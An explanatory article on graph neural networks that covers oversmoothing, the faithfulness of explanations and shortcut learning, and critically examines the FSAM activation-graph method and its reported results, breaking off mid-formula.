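# When a graph neural network gains accuracy without better reasons: internal structure, shortcuts and their detection

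## Graph neural networks, their explanations, and what counts as a wrong reason

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model whose input is a graph, a set of nodes linked by edges. Chemists use GNNs to predict the properties of molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Other uses include product recommendation and traffic forecasting. The network computes a vector of numbers for each node by repeatedly combining it with the vectors of the node's neighbours, then predicts labels from the result. Developers usually judge a GNN by its accuracy, the share of labels it predicts correctly on examples kept out of training. Accuracy doesn't show which part of the graph the predictions were based on. A network can gain accuracy by using a feature that is only correlated with the label in the available data, and its predictions will then fail when the data change.

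GNNs do two main kinds of classification. In node classification, each node has its own label. Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced a widely used GNN, the graph convolutional network (GCN), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* and tested it on node classification. One of their datasets, Cora, has 2,708 documents and 5,429 citation links. Each document comes with a list of its words, and the network must sort the documents into seven classes after training on only 20 labels per class. In graph classification, the whole graph has one label, such as whether a molecule causes genetic mutations. The network must then combine all its node vectors into one, for instance by averaging them, before predicting the label.

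### One layer, worked by hand

The repeated combining of vectors goes by the name of message passing. In the general form that Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, give, each node receives a message from every neighbour, one function merges the messages, and another uses the merged message to update the node's own vector. GNN designs differ in their choice of these functions. In the GCN the whole step fits into one formula, which for a single node $i$ reads:

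$$h_i^{(l+1)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in N_i \cup \{i\}} \frac{h_j^{(l)}\, W^{(l)}}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}\Big)$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector of node $i$ after $l$ layers, written as a row, and $h_i^{(0)}$ holds the node's input features. The sum runs over the node's neighbours $N_i$ and the node itself, so the node keeps part of its own vector. This treats each node as having a link to itself, and $d_i$ counts the links of node $i$, including this self-link. Training adjusts the weights $W^{(l)}$, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero.

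Take three nodes in a row, a–b–c, and give each a single input number: 1 for a, 0 for b and c. With self-links the nodes have 2, 3 and 2 links. The formula scales whatever passes between two nodes by one over the square root of the product of their link counts. That makes 1/2 from a to itself and from c to itself, 1/3 from b to itself, and 1/√6, about 0.41, along each of the two edges. Set the weight to 1. ReLU then has nothing to do, since no number is negative, and the layer gives:

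- a: 0.50 × 1 + 0.41 × 0 = 0.50
- b: 0.41 × 1 + 0.33 × 0 + 0.41 × 0 = 0.41
- c: 0.41 × 0 + 0.50 × 0 = 0

The input at a has affected b but not c, which lies two steps away. A second layer gives 0.42, 0.34 and 0.17, so c now depends on a. In general, a GCN with $L$ layers computes a node's output from nodes at most $L$ steps away.

In practice each node has a vector of many numbers. One coordinate of a layer's output is a hidden unit, and it has one activation value per node. The layer in the example above has a single hidden unit with activations 0.50, 0.41 and 0. Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) call a hidden unit a neuron in *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*. In *Towards semantic understanding of graph neural network layers embedding*, Raj and Mileo (2026) construct a further graph for each layer of a GNN, called an activation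 graph, with hidden units as its vertices.

If the three-node example continues for many layers, the vectors lose almost everything that distinguished the nodes at the start. The difference between a and c starts at 1 and halves with each layer, so it is below 0.001 after ten layers. The values settle at about 0.29 for a and c and 0.35 for b, which is higher only because b has more links. Other starting numbers would lead to the same proportions.

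This is oversmoothing, the tendency of node vectors to become alike as layers are added. Rusch, Bronstein and Mishra (2023), in *A Survey on Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks*, define it as an exponential fall, layer by layer, in a measure of how much the node vectors differ. Their preferred measure is based on the Dirichlet energy,

$$\mathcal{E}(X) = \frac{1}{v}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \in N_i}\lVert X_i - X_j\rVert^2$$

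where $v$ is the number of nodes and $N_i$ the set of neighbours of node $i$. For a GCN the appropriate version first divides each vector by the square root of the node's link count, because the vectors converge to a constant scaled by degree. In the example this energy falls from 0.33 to 0.046 and then to 0.011. The drop agrees with a bound in *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026), by which each propagation step on this graph must cut the energy at least fourfold.

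Oversmoothing is a property of hidden vectors, and it is less closely related to accuracy than it may seem. Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer (2026), in *Position*, trained GCNs of different depths on Cora. Accuracy was 77.1% with two layers, 74.3% with four, 36.0% with eight and 31.9% with sixteen. GCNII, a variant that feeds the initial vectors back in at every layer, scored 76.3% with both two and 64 layers. Preventing oversmoothing kept the deep network accurate but did not make it better than a shallow one. Kormann and colleagues conclude that accuracy and oversmoothing are mostly uncorrelated, and they suspect that distant nodes carry little information about the label. Some smoothing helps, since it draws nodes of the same class together before it erases the differences between classes.

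### Explaining one prediction, or a whole model

An instance-level explanation accounts for a single prediction. For example, if a GNN labels a molecule as mutagenic, an explanation method might mark the atoms and bonds of a nitro group (NO₂) as the basis of that prediction. The marked part is the explanation subgraph. Some methods are separate from the GNN and explain it after training, while a self-explaining GNN first selects a subgraph and then classifies from it.

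A model-level explanation describes the network's behaviour over a whole class or dataset. Xuanyuan and colleagues trained a three-layer GNN on MUTAG, a benchmark of mutagenic and non-mutagenic molecules, and searched for the logical description that best fitted each hidden unit's activations. One unit responded to nitro groups and another to carbon rings. On graphs from the film database IMDb, labelled "action" or "romance", they found one unit that was active on nodes with at most seven neighbours and counted strongly towards action, and another that was active on nodes with at most five neighbours and counted strongly towards romance. These descriptions of the units may well be accurate even if such small differences in the size of a community have nothing to do with what makes a film a romance.

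Model-level explanations are hard to check because nobody knows in advance which features a network has learned for a class. *GNNInterpreter* (2022), a method that generates example graphs for each class, therefore tests whether the network assigns a generated graph to the intended class with a score close to 1, which requires no reference answer. A high score is good evidence that the network responds to the pattern in that graph, but it provides no evidence that the pattern is the right one to respond to.

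### Three separate questions

Discussions of explanations often conflate three questions: whether the prediction is correct, whether the explanation identifies what the model used, and whether the pattern the model used determines the label. Anyone with the true label can answer the first. The other two take more work, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

An explanation is faithful if it names what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They wrote about language processing, but the distinction also applies to graphs. A plausible explanation matches what people believe should determine the label, but the model may not work that way. They reject human judgement as a test of faithfulness for this reason, and because people who understood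 the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

*Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) defines faithfulness formally. An explanation subgraph is strictly sufficient if no change to the rest of the graph changes the model's output, and strictly necessary if every change to the subgraph changes the output. A strictly faithful explanation meets both conditions. Practical tests are looser. They delete some edges or blank out some features and measure how much the output changes. On one benchmark, Azzolin and colleagues reversed the order of the two highest-scoring models by changing which edits the test allowed, although the margins were small. A faithfulness score therefore means little without a description of the test used. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*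 (2026), a thesis on language models, still treats the validation of faithfulness as an open problem.

Comparing an explanation with a known correct subgraph can penalise an explainer for describing the network accurately. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*, point out that several rationales can lead to the same correct label, and that a trained GNN may use only one of them, or something else entirely. In MUTAG, for example, a carbon ring with either an NH₂ or an NO₂ group counts as a valid explanation. If the network uses neither, an explainer that reports what the network does use will score badly against the reference answer. Their benchmark scores accuracy and faithfulness separately, alongside stability and fairness. The accuracy score measures the overlap between the explanation and the known correct subgraph. The faithfulness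 score measures how much the predicted probabilities change when only the features marked by the explanation keep their values.

The question of what determines the label concerns the world, or at least the process that generated the data. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks*, divide an input graph $G$ into a causal part $C$ and a non-causal part $S$, and require that

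$$Y = f_Y(C), \qquad Y \perp S \mid C$$

The label $Y$ is a function of $C$, and once $C$ is known, $S$ adds no information about $Y$. $S$ may still correlate with the label, because $C$ influences $S$ or because something else influences both. In the synthetic example, a small motif such as a "house" shape determines the label, and a larger base graph such as a tree carries the motif. If 90% of the houses in the training data sit on trees, the tree predicts the label "house" very well but plays no part in determining it.

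The causal subgraph is the part of the graph that determines the label, and a spurious subgraph is a part that only correlates with the label. *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* (Younesian, Azzolin et al., 2026) uses the same terms. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training distribution but does not determine it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) calls this pattern a shortcut feature and uses "shortcut" for the decision rule, but the difference rarely matters.

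These definitions assume that each graph contains a compact part, the causal subgraph, that determines the label, which is not true of every dataset. Azzolin and colleagues expect no causal subgraph in SST2, a dataset of sentences represented as graphs. On SST2, the explanations of several specialised networks tended to spread almost evenly over the whole graph. It is unclear what the right reason would be when no causal subgraph exists.

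### A nitro group and a chlorine atom

In an invented example, a molecule is toxic if and only if it contains a nitro group. In the training data, nearly all toxic molecules also happen to contain a chlorine atom, and nearly all harmless ones lack it. The nitro group is the causal subgraph, and the chlorine atom is a spurious one. One network has learned to respond to the nitro group and another to the chlorine.

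| Molecule | Nitro group | Chlorine | True label | Nitro network | Chlorine network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | toxic | toxic | toxic |
| 2 | no | yes | harmless | harmless | toxic |
| 3 | yes | no | toxic | toxic | harmless |

Both networks classify molecule 1 correctly. The nitro network does so for the right reason, but the chlorine network is right for the wrong reason because its prediction rests on a shortcut.

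The chlorine network is wrong on molecule 2, and a faithful explanation of its prediction marks the chlorine atom. A chemist would find that explanation implausible and might well blame the explanation method, but the method is correct and the network is at fault. If a method marked the nitro group as the chlorine network's reason on molecule 1, the chemist would find the explanation more plausible, but it would be false. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that such plausible but unfaithful explanations may be the worst case, and they give the example of a judge who mistakes one for the real basis of a prediction about reoffending.

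The wording is recent in machine learning. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) trained models with a penalty for using features that annotators had marked as irrelevant. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) examined language models that predicted whether one sentence follows from another largely from the words the two shared. The worry is older, and Geirhos and colleagues list some of its earlier names, including the "Clever Hans effect", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

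### Why an ordinary test set cannot separate the two networks

Developers normally set aside a random part of their data for testing, so the test set has the same regularities as the training set. Suppose that 98% of the molecules contain both the nitro group and chlorine or neither, and that 2% contain just one of them. The nitro network scores 100% and the chlorine network 98%. The chlorine network's 2% error rate is no sign of a wrong reason, since most trained networks make a few errors. A nitro network that misclassified 3% of molecules for unrelated reasons would score 97%, and a developer who chose by accuracy would pick the chlorine network over it. If chlorine and the nitro group always appeared together, the two original networks would agree on every molecule, and no test set of any size drawn in this way could distinguish them.

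Geirhos and colleagues showed the same thing with pictures of stars and moons. A classifier could tell them apart by the object's shape, its position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and any of these rules would work on similar test pictures. The standard network they trained had learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance when they changed where the objects appeared.

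A shifted test, in which the link between shortcut and label has changed or no longer holds, can separate such rules. If a coin toss decides which molecules contain chlorine, the nitro network still scores 100% and the chlorine network drops to about 50%. Sometimes the shift happens by accident. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia on X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped because pneumonia is more common at some hospitals than at others. To build a shifted test on purpose, a developer must already suspect a particular shortcut. A faithful explanation could raise that suspicion, because on molecule 1 it would mark different atoms for the two networks even though their predictions agree.

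## A graph of hidden units, and the cases where accuracy rose but the graph did not improve

Functional semantic activation mapping (FSAM) turns each layer of a trained GNN into an activation graph and examines how the hidden units group together, without needing a suspected shortcut to start from. Raj and Mileo, of Dublin City University, introduced the method in a 2024 conference paper and extended it in a 2026 journal paper. They report cases in which accuracy rose but the activation graph did not improve, and suggest that the network may then be right for the wrong reasons. If that inference held, a developer could identify suspect networks without testing on shifted data or knowing the causal subgraph. The published results give the inference very little support. Some of the numbers conflict, and the activation graph contains no information about what determines the label.

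### From activations to communities

Researchers first applied this approach to convolutional networks, the kind mostly used on images, and later to GNNs. Horta and Mileo (2019), in *Towards explaining deep neural networks through graph analysis*, represented a trained network as a graph whose edges encode statistical correlations between its units. Researchers in this line of work call this a co-activation graph. Horta, Tiddi and colleagues (2021) continued the work in *Extracting knowledge from deep neural networks through graph analysis*.

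FSAM starts from a matrix of activations. A layer with 32 hidden units, applied to the 2,708 documents of Cora, gives 2,708 rows and 32 columns, and each column holds one unit's activation on every node. The method then compares the columns in pairs, using Spearman's rank correlation as the weight of the edge between two units:

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(\mathrm{rank}(a_i),\, \mathrm{rank}(a_j))}{\sigma_{\mathrm{rank}(a_i)}\;\sigma_{\mathrm{rank}(a_j)}}$$

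Here $a_i$ is the column of unit $i$, and ranking replaces each activation by its position from smallest to largest. The coefficient therefore depends only on how closely the two units' orderings of the nodes agree. It is 1 if the orderings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Take two units and five nodes, and suppose that the network assigns the last two nodes to some class:

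| Node | Unit 1 | Rank | Unit 2 | Rank | Predicted as the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.3 | 3 | no |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.2 | 2 | no |
| 4 | 0.9 | 4 | 0.8 | 5 | yes |
| 5 | 1.2 | 5 | 0.7 | 4 | yes |

The ranks differ by one on four of the nodes, so the squared differences add up to 4. Without ties, the formula reduces to 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8, which is the weight of the edge between these units.

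The next step relates each unit to the classes. For a class $c$, FSAM divides the nodes into those that the network predicts as $c$ and all the rest, and compares the unit's mean activation in the two groups. The usual measure is the point-biserial correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between the activation and a variable equal to 1 for nodes in the class and 0 for the others. Raj and Mileo print this formula for it:

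$$r_{pb} = \frac{\bar a_{c} - \bar a_{\neg c}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}\sqrt{\frac{n_c\, n_{\neg c}}{n^2}}$$

For the first unit, the two means are 1.05 and 0.33. The pooled standard deviation $s_{\text{pooled}}$, which measures the spread within the groups, is 0.21, so the printed formula gives about 1.68, although no correlation can exceed 1. The standard formula divides by the standard deviation of all five activations, 0.39, and gives 0.91. The printed formula has no upper limit because the pooled standard deviation does not grow as the group means move apart, whereas the overall standard deviation does and so keeps the ratio within bounds.

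The journal publishes submissions and reviews openly. The first manuscript, *Towards Semantic Understanding of GNN Layers embedding with Functional-Semantic Activation Mapping*, uses the same pooled spread as the published version but has $n(n-1)$ under the root instead of $n^2$. It would give 1.87 here. The slip may be partly harmless, because for a given graph and class the printed quantity rises whenever the true correlation rises, so it still ranks the units correctly. But an average over units, which Raj and Mileo list among their metrics, would give too much weight to the few units with the strongest link to a class. It is unclear whether their code uses the same formula, because none of their tables gives a value for it.

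A layer with 32 units has 496 possible edges. FSAM removes those that are not statistically significant, a step Raj and Mileo call dynamic thresholding. They do not give the cut-off in the paper, but in their first letter to the reviewers they set it at a p-value below 0.01. On a dataset as large as Amazon Photos, which has 7,650 nodes, a correlation of about 0.03 would pass this test if the nodes were independent, so the filter probably leaves most edges in place. One reviewer complained that a figure of the graph was a "Ball of Edges and Nodes" that no human could interpret.

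FSAM then looks for communities with the Louvain method, a standard algorithm that moves vertices between groups as long as this raises the edge weight inside groups relative to what chance would produce. It runs on each layer separately, and FSAM matches communities at different depths by the similarity of their activation profiles. However, Raj and Mileo report the communities as lists of classes, such as cameras, lenses and camera bags. The figures in the first manuscript show the predicted classes as extra vertices beside the hidden units, which may be how classes end up in communities of units. The published paper does not describe this step. In the first letter, Raj and Mileo wrote that attention scores map the activations to the final class, but a GCN does not compute attention scores.

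Finally, Raj and Mileo measure the overlap between classes with the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of units two classes share divided by the number of units associated with either. If one class is associated with units 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another with units 3, 4 and 5, they share two of five units, so the coefficient is 0.4. Raj and Mileo plot this coefficient against the number of mistakes and find that classes with more overlap produce more errors, for example memory cards and accessories in Amazon Photos. At one point, however, they describe the coefficient as the similarity between two classes' misclassifications instead of their activations. If they calculated it that way, a correlation with mistakes would be almost automatic.

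### The experiments

Raj and Mileo trained GCNs with one to five layers on six node-classification datasets. Cora, CiteSeer (3,312 papers) and PubMed (19,717 papers) are citation networks. Amazon Photos and Amazon Computers (13,752 products) link products that people often buy together, and Coauthor CS links 18,333 computer scientists who have co-written papers. Every network had 32 hidden channels per layer and used dropout of 0.5 (training switches off a random half of the units at each step). They trained each one for 200 passes over the training data, using the same random seed throughout.

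For three datasets and up to four layers, the paper gives an accuracy and a "Pearson correlation". It also gives the number of mistakes at each depth:

| Dataset | Layers | Accuracy | Pearson correlation | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Photos | 1 | 0.95 ± 0.038 | 0.681 | 452 |
| | 2 | 0.96 ± 0.053 | 0.650 | 410 |
| | 3 | 0.94 ± 0.042 | 0.752 | 497 |
| | 4 | 0.93 ± 0.048 | 0.780 | 406 |
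| Coauthor CS | 1 | 0.98 ± 0.010 | 0.589 | 1,318 |
| | 2 | 0.97 ± 0.045 | 0.756 | 1,388 |
| | 3 | 0.96 ± 0.035 | 0.819 | 1,410 |
| | 4 | 0.95 ± 0.032 | 0.834 | 1,542 |
| Amazon Computers | 1 | 0.89 ± 0.038 | 0.683 | 452 |
| | 2 | 0.91 ± 0.036 | 0.630 | 410 |
| | 3 | 0.88 ± 0.038 | 0.785 | 397 |
| | 4 | 0.86 ± 0.042 | 0.917 | 406 |

Raj and Mileo report only mistake counts and communities for Cora and PubMed, and only running times for CiteSeer. They also name two metrics that would describe the activation graph directly: the mean absolute Spearman correlation between units and the mean correlation of units with classes. Neither appears in the tables.

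The overall trend is believable. On Coauthor CS, accuracy falls by about a point with each added layer while the correlation rises, and on the two Amazon datasets the best network has two layers. This fits other researchers' earlier findings on oversmoothing. The claim about wrong reasons also needs cases where accuracy and the quality of the graph do not improve together.

### Where accuracy and the graph are said to diverge

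Raj and Mileo offer three such cases. On Amazon Computers, going from one layer to two raised accuracy from 0.89 to 0.91 and cut the mistakes from 452 to 410, but the correlation fell from 0.683 to 0.630. They suggest that the network may have made correct classifications "without fully distinct semantic representations". With four layers on the same dataset, they write that accuracy recovered slightly, to 89%, while the correlation reached 0.917, which they take as a sign of heavy overlap between units. On Amazon Photos, going from three layers to four cut the mistakes from 497 to 406, but the communities in the four-layer network seemed blurred to them. Cameras had a community to themselves, while lenses shared one with accessories, memory cards and batteries.

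Raj and Mileo also report the converse, in which accuracy falls and the graph improves, and propose that a network may learn something more meaningful from its misclassifications. The clearest candidate is Coauthor CS with two layers, where mistakes rose from 1,318 to 1,388. In their table of communities, they list this step as an improvement in community structure because human-computer interaction moved into the community of machine learning, data mining, language processing and AI. But in the running text, they describe the same move as the onset of overlap between activations, which is their usual sign of a worse graph.

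Raj and Mileo call a graph coherent if its communities are compact, well separated and aligned with the boundaries between classes, but they report no measure of compactness, separation or overall quality. Their judgement therefore depends on whether the class names in a community seem to belong together. For example, they find it unexpected that the one-layer network on Coauthor CS groups computer networking with robotics and computer vision. But a network can group classes in ways that surprise people and still use the right patterns.

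### The same fall, read in opposite ways

Raj and Mileo give opposite interpretations of the move from one layer to two on Amazon Computers. When discussing accuracy, they take the fall in correlation from 0.683 to 0.630 to mean that the units remained well separated and that the graph matched the better class distinction. A few pages later, they treat the same fall as a warning that the predictions may be right for the wrong reason, although their table of communities marks this step as an improvement. On Amazon Photos, accuracy also rises, by a point, while the correlation falls from 0.681 to 0.650, but there they interpret the fall only favorably.

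Under the interpretation they use most often, a higher correlation means more overlap and a worse graph. In all nine steps from one depth to the next in the table, accuracy and correlation move in opposite directions, so by this standard the graph improved every time accuracy rose and got worse every time it fell. Across the four depths, the two columns correlate at about −0.98 for Amazon Photos, −0.92 for Coauthor CS and −0.97 for Amazon Computers. Each figure comes from only four points, but a measure that follows accuracy this closely is of little use for detecting when accuracy is misleading.

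The four-layer network on Amazon Computers shows an ordinary decline, in which accuracy falls and the hidden units become more correlated. The table gives its accuracy as 0.86, and Raj and Mileo write in their later discussion of mistakes that accuracy decreased at four layers. If the accuracy were 89%, the network would be an exception, because accuracy would have risen by a point while the correlation jumped.

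It is also unclear what the correlation measures. The note under the table describes it as the linear association between FSAM metrics and accuracy across depths. When a reviewer asked how it was computed, Raj and Mileo answered in their second letter that they had correlated the average FSAM metric at each depth with the accuracy at that depth, from one layer to four. That calculation gives one number per dataset, but the table has four per dataset. Elsewhere in the published paper, they interpret a higher value as more overlap between activations, or as a closer link between class overlap and mistakes. In one summary, they say the rise with depth means that "semantic patterns strengthen". The same sentence puts the rise at up to 0.328, which no dataset shows. That figure is exactly the difference between the four-layer value for Amazon Computers and the one-layer value for Coauthor CS.

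### Small differences and conflicting counts

Even if the correlation did measure the quality of the graph, the differences in accuracy would be too small to support a conclusion. The gains in the first two layers are one point on Amazon Photos and two on Amazon Computers, while the reported spreads are around four points. The source of these spreads is also uncertain, because Raj and Mileo used one fixed random seed and do not say what varied between runs.

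Raj and Mileo added the spreads, p-values and confidence intervals after a reviewer asked for significance tests, and their second manuscript already contains them in their final form. Each 95% confidence interval for accuracy equals the mean plus or minus one printed spread, after rounding. If the spread is a standard deviation, as they say in their first letter, this is not how one normally calculates such an interval. The p-values for the correlations, from 0.001 to 0.041, cannot come from the four-point calculation in their second letter, because with four points a correlation must reach 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level, and the highest in the table is 0.917. In any case, the tests compare one layer with four, and nobody tested the steps from one layer to two or from three to four, where the supposed divergences occur.

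The mistake counts are also inconsistent with the reported accuracies. On Amazon Photos, mistakes fall by 18% between three and four layers, yet accuracy also falls, from 0.94 to 0.93, which is impossible if both were measured on the same nodes. Amazon Computers has the same problem between two and three layers, where there are 13 fewer mistakes but accuracy drops by three points. The two Amazon datasets also have identical counts at one, two and four layers (452, 410 and 406), and their three-layer counts differ by exactly 100. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, since the two product networks are very different sizes. A copying error seems more probable, in which case at least one of the reported falls in mistakes may belong to the wrong dataset.

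Some of the percentages are impossible because they imply more predictions than the dataset has items. Raj and Mileo give the 1,318 mistakes on Coauthor CS as 5.2%, which implies about 25,300 predictions for 18,333 people. The 452 mistakes on Amazon Photos, at 4.7%, imply about 9,600 predictions for 7,650 products, and the 220 on Cora, at 6.1%, imply about 3,600 for 2,708 documents. In the first letter they describe the percentages as relative to the total predictions per class, but that would make the denominators smaller, so it does not explain the excess. Cora is also marked as having increased accuracy at three layers, although its mistakes rose from 356 to 364.

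Without a corrected table, the three cases cannot serve as evidence that accuracy rose while internal structure did not improve. The networks may still have behaved as the paper describes, since typing errors in tables are common and a corrected version might remove most of the conflicts.

### A clean graph can belong to a network with a shortcut

Even with better numbers, Raj and Mileo's argument would have a deeper problem. They take correlated units as a sign that the network has blurred its classes, and blurred classes as a sign that it is using a wrong reason, but neither conclusion follows.

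The five-node example is already a counterexample to the first one. Its two units have a correlation of 0.8, about as high as the values that Raj and Mileo associate with oversmoothing, yet each of them separates the class perfectly. The first unit is at 0.9 or above on both nodes of the class and at 0.5 or below on the others, and the second leaves a similar gap. Two units that respond to the same useful pattern will always correlate strongly, so a strong correlation does not by itself show oversmoothing. Oversmoothing does produce correlated units, because once link counts are almost all that distinguishes a GCN's node vectors, all units rank the nodes in the same order or in reverse.

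The second step fails because a shortcut can produce an excellent graph. In the earlier invented example, one network predicts toxicity from a nitro group and the other from a chlorine atom. Here, each unit has one activation per molecule instead of one per node. A unit that detects chlorine will correlate almost perfectly with the chlorine network's prediction "toxic", and another unit may respond to the absence of chlorine. The graph has clear communities and little overlap between the classes. The nitro network has the same graph, although its units detect different patterns. FSAM cannot distinguish the two networks because it records how units relate to each other and to the predicted class, whereas whether a pattern is a shortcut depends on how it relates to the true label.

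Grouping the nodes by predicted class makes this worse, because a unit can then correlate strongly with a class by driving the network's errors as well as its correct predictions. The published formula groups them this way, although Raj and Mileo told a reviewer in their second letter that they used the true classes. Using the true classes would not help much, because a shortcut by definition correlates with the true label in the training distribution.

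Correlation also does not show whether a unit affects the prediction. A unit may be active on every node of a class even though later layers make no use of it. Raj and Mileo did not suppress units to see what changed, which would have tested this directly. They also did not use a dataset with a known shortcut to check whether FSAM flags the networks that rely on the shortcut and no others. Without such a check, we cannot tell how often a network with a poor graph predicts for the wrong reasons.

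FSAM might still show which classes a network treats as similar. The link between overlapping units and frequent mistakes is plausible and could help a developer decide where to look. But the ordinary error count also reveals when the network confuses two classes, and shortcuts are dangerous mainly where that count is low.

### What the reviewers asked

Several reviewers raised these points before publication. Lia Morra, of the Politecnico di Torino, who signed the review, found the topic important and credited the experiments with showing that networks with more layers have less specialised units. Morra also wrote that the concept of quality was "vaguely defined" and that it was unclear whether anyone had validated FSAM against a reference standard. Morra then asked whether FSAM has some advantage in detecting oversmoothing, a well-known effect, or whether its agreement with that effect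 is itself the validation. Raj and Mileo replied that FSAM does not try to solve oversmoothing but tracks where and when it occurs at the level of single units. Their reply explains FSAM's purpose but leaves the question of validation open. If agreement with oversmoothing is the validation, it supports FSAM as a detector of oversmoothing and not of wrong reasons.

An anonymous reviewer objected that the manuscript treated FSAM graphs as if they always represented correct semantic relationships, and suggested asking domain experts. Raj and Mileo replied that their community analysis and the correlation between class similarity and errors were more objective evidence. They said they had assessed the quality of the representation, not of explanations, "which we have not generated yet", and that human evaluation would come later. The reviewer also noted that high correlations do not prove causation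 and asked what would happen if Raj and Mileo suppressed certain units. They agreed this was worth doing but said they first had to work out which units to suppress and what effect to expect.

That reply is reasonable but limited. The hard part of such an experiment is deciding in advance what should happen, and doing so would have required them to state what a wrong reason looks like in an activation graph. The published paper still keeps the strong wording, crediting FSAM with identifying "where correct classifications stem from flawed reasoning patterns".

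Another reviewer questioned whether the hidden layers need to make sense to people. A network's intermediate steps may correspond to no human concept, and this need not be a fault. Raj and Mileo compared GNNs with image networks, whose layers tend to progress from simple to complex concepts, and argued that extracting concepts from the intermediate layers requires knowing how those layers relate to the classes. The analogy is a reason to examine the layers, but it does not establish that a layer without recognisable concepts is using the wrong patterns. Other researchers have scored how well single hidden units match given concepts, which is a more direct test of this. The same reviewer considered the main findings, misalignment and oversmoothing, already well known.

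Reviewers also asked for a comparison with other explanation methods. Raj and Mileo replied that most of these explain single predictions and are not comparable with a model-level method. They added one picture from XGNN, which generates a typical graph for each class, but no quantitative comparison. The second round of review dealt mostly with definitions and missing details, and the journal then accepted the paper. A reviewer in that round suggested widening the layers instead of adding more, and applying FSAM at different points during training. The paper now lists both as future work.

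### Work since then

Raj and Mileo have since described FSAM more modestly. Their 2025 survey, *Neurosymbolic Methods for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, classifies it as a diagnostic mapping of internal representations that does not extract explicit knowledge such as rules. *ActiMine-GNN*, their October 2025 workshop paper, still credits FSAM with helping to detect correct predictions made for incorrect reasons, but acknowledges that it produces neither decision rules nor explanations of single predictions.

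ActiMine-GNN also extracts activations but drops the correlation graph. It marks each unit as on or off at each node, searches for sets of units that are often on together, and trains a small decision tree to predict the label from how common these sets are in a graph. Each path through the tree is a rule, and the nodes that satisfy the rule form an explanation subgraph. This subgraph can be tested directly by removing everything else from the input and checking whether the GNN still predicts the same class. On a synthetic dataset and two molecular ones, the prediction stayed the same in 94%, 91% and 88% of the test graphs that the rules covered, with 15% to 18% of the nodes kept.

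This is a clear step beyond correlations, though the test has weaknesses. For each graph, Raj and Mileo tried several ways of drawing the subgraph and kept the one that scored best, which raises the results. They also cite an "infidelity" of 6% to 12% as evidence that deleting the subgraph hurts the prediction, but they define infidelity as one minus the first score, so it involves no deletion. The only deletion result they describe is for a single rule on the synthetic data, where removing the marked node from a ring of five changed the prediction in 94% of the graphs to which the rule applied. Even a complete set of such tests would show only whether the explanation is faithful. The synthetic dataset has a known causal subgraph, a ring or a house shape, but no planted shortcut to compete with it, so the experiment cannot show whether the rules would expose a network that relied on one.

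Horta and Mileo also helped extend the co-activation graph to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. In *Adapting Graph-Based Analysis for Knowledge Extraction from Transformer Models*, Weil, Horta and colleagues (2025) applied it to models including the pre-trained BERT, and again found that the network more often confuses classes with similar activations. The link between overlap and errors is more credible now that it has appeared in image networks, GNNs and transformers, but it still concerns errors, not the reasons behind correct predictions.

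Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, studied networks that choose actions step by step. They combined the graph with model checking, a formal technique that determines whether a policy can behave unsafely. The model checker establishes, independently of the activations, what the network does. They then used the graph to study how the network does it. The FSAM experiments had no such independent reference for whether a network's reasons were right.

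## Other studies that measure accuracy and explanation quality together

Researchers who did not use FSAM have compared accuracy with how readable a network's hidden units are or how good its explanations are. In several of these studies, accuracy stays level while the other measure changes. But a fall in readability does not show that a network has begun to use a shortcut, and some very readable hidden units encode shortcuts.

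### Matching a hidden unit to a concept

FSAM compares hidden units with one another, while another approach compares each unit with a list of concepts that people understand. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, developed a version for image and language networks, and Xuanyuan and colleagues adapted it to GNNs. In a GNN, a concept is a yes-or-no property of a node, such as "is oxygen" or "is next to oxygen". The method combines these properties into longer descriptions using "and", "or" and "not". Trying every combination would take too long, so the search keeps the ten best descriptions at each length and extends only those.

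To score a description, the method applies a threshold to decide at which nodes the unit is on, and then multiplies two fractions:

$$\text{score} = \frac{|C \cap U|}{|C \cup U|} \times \frac{\sum_{i \in C} a_i}{\sum_i a_i}$$

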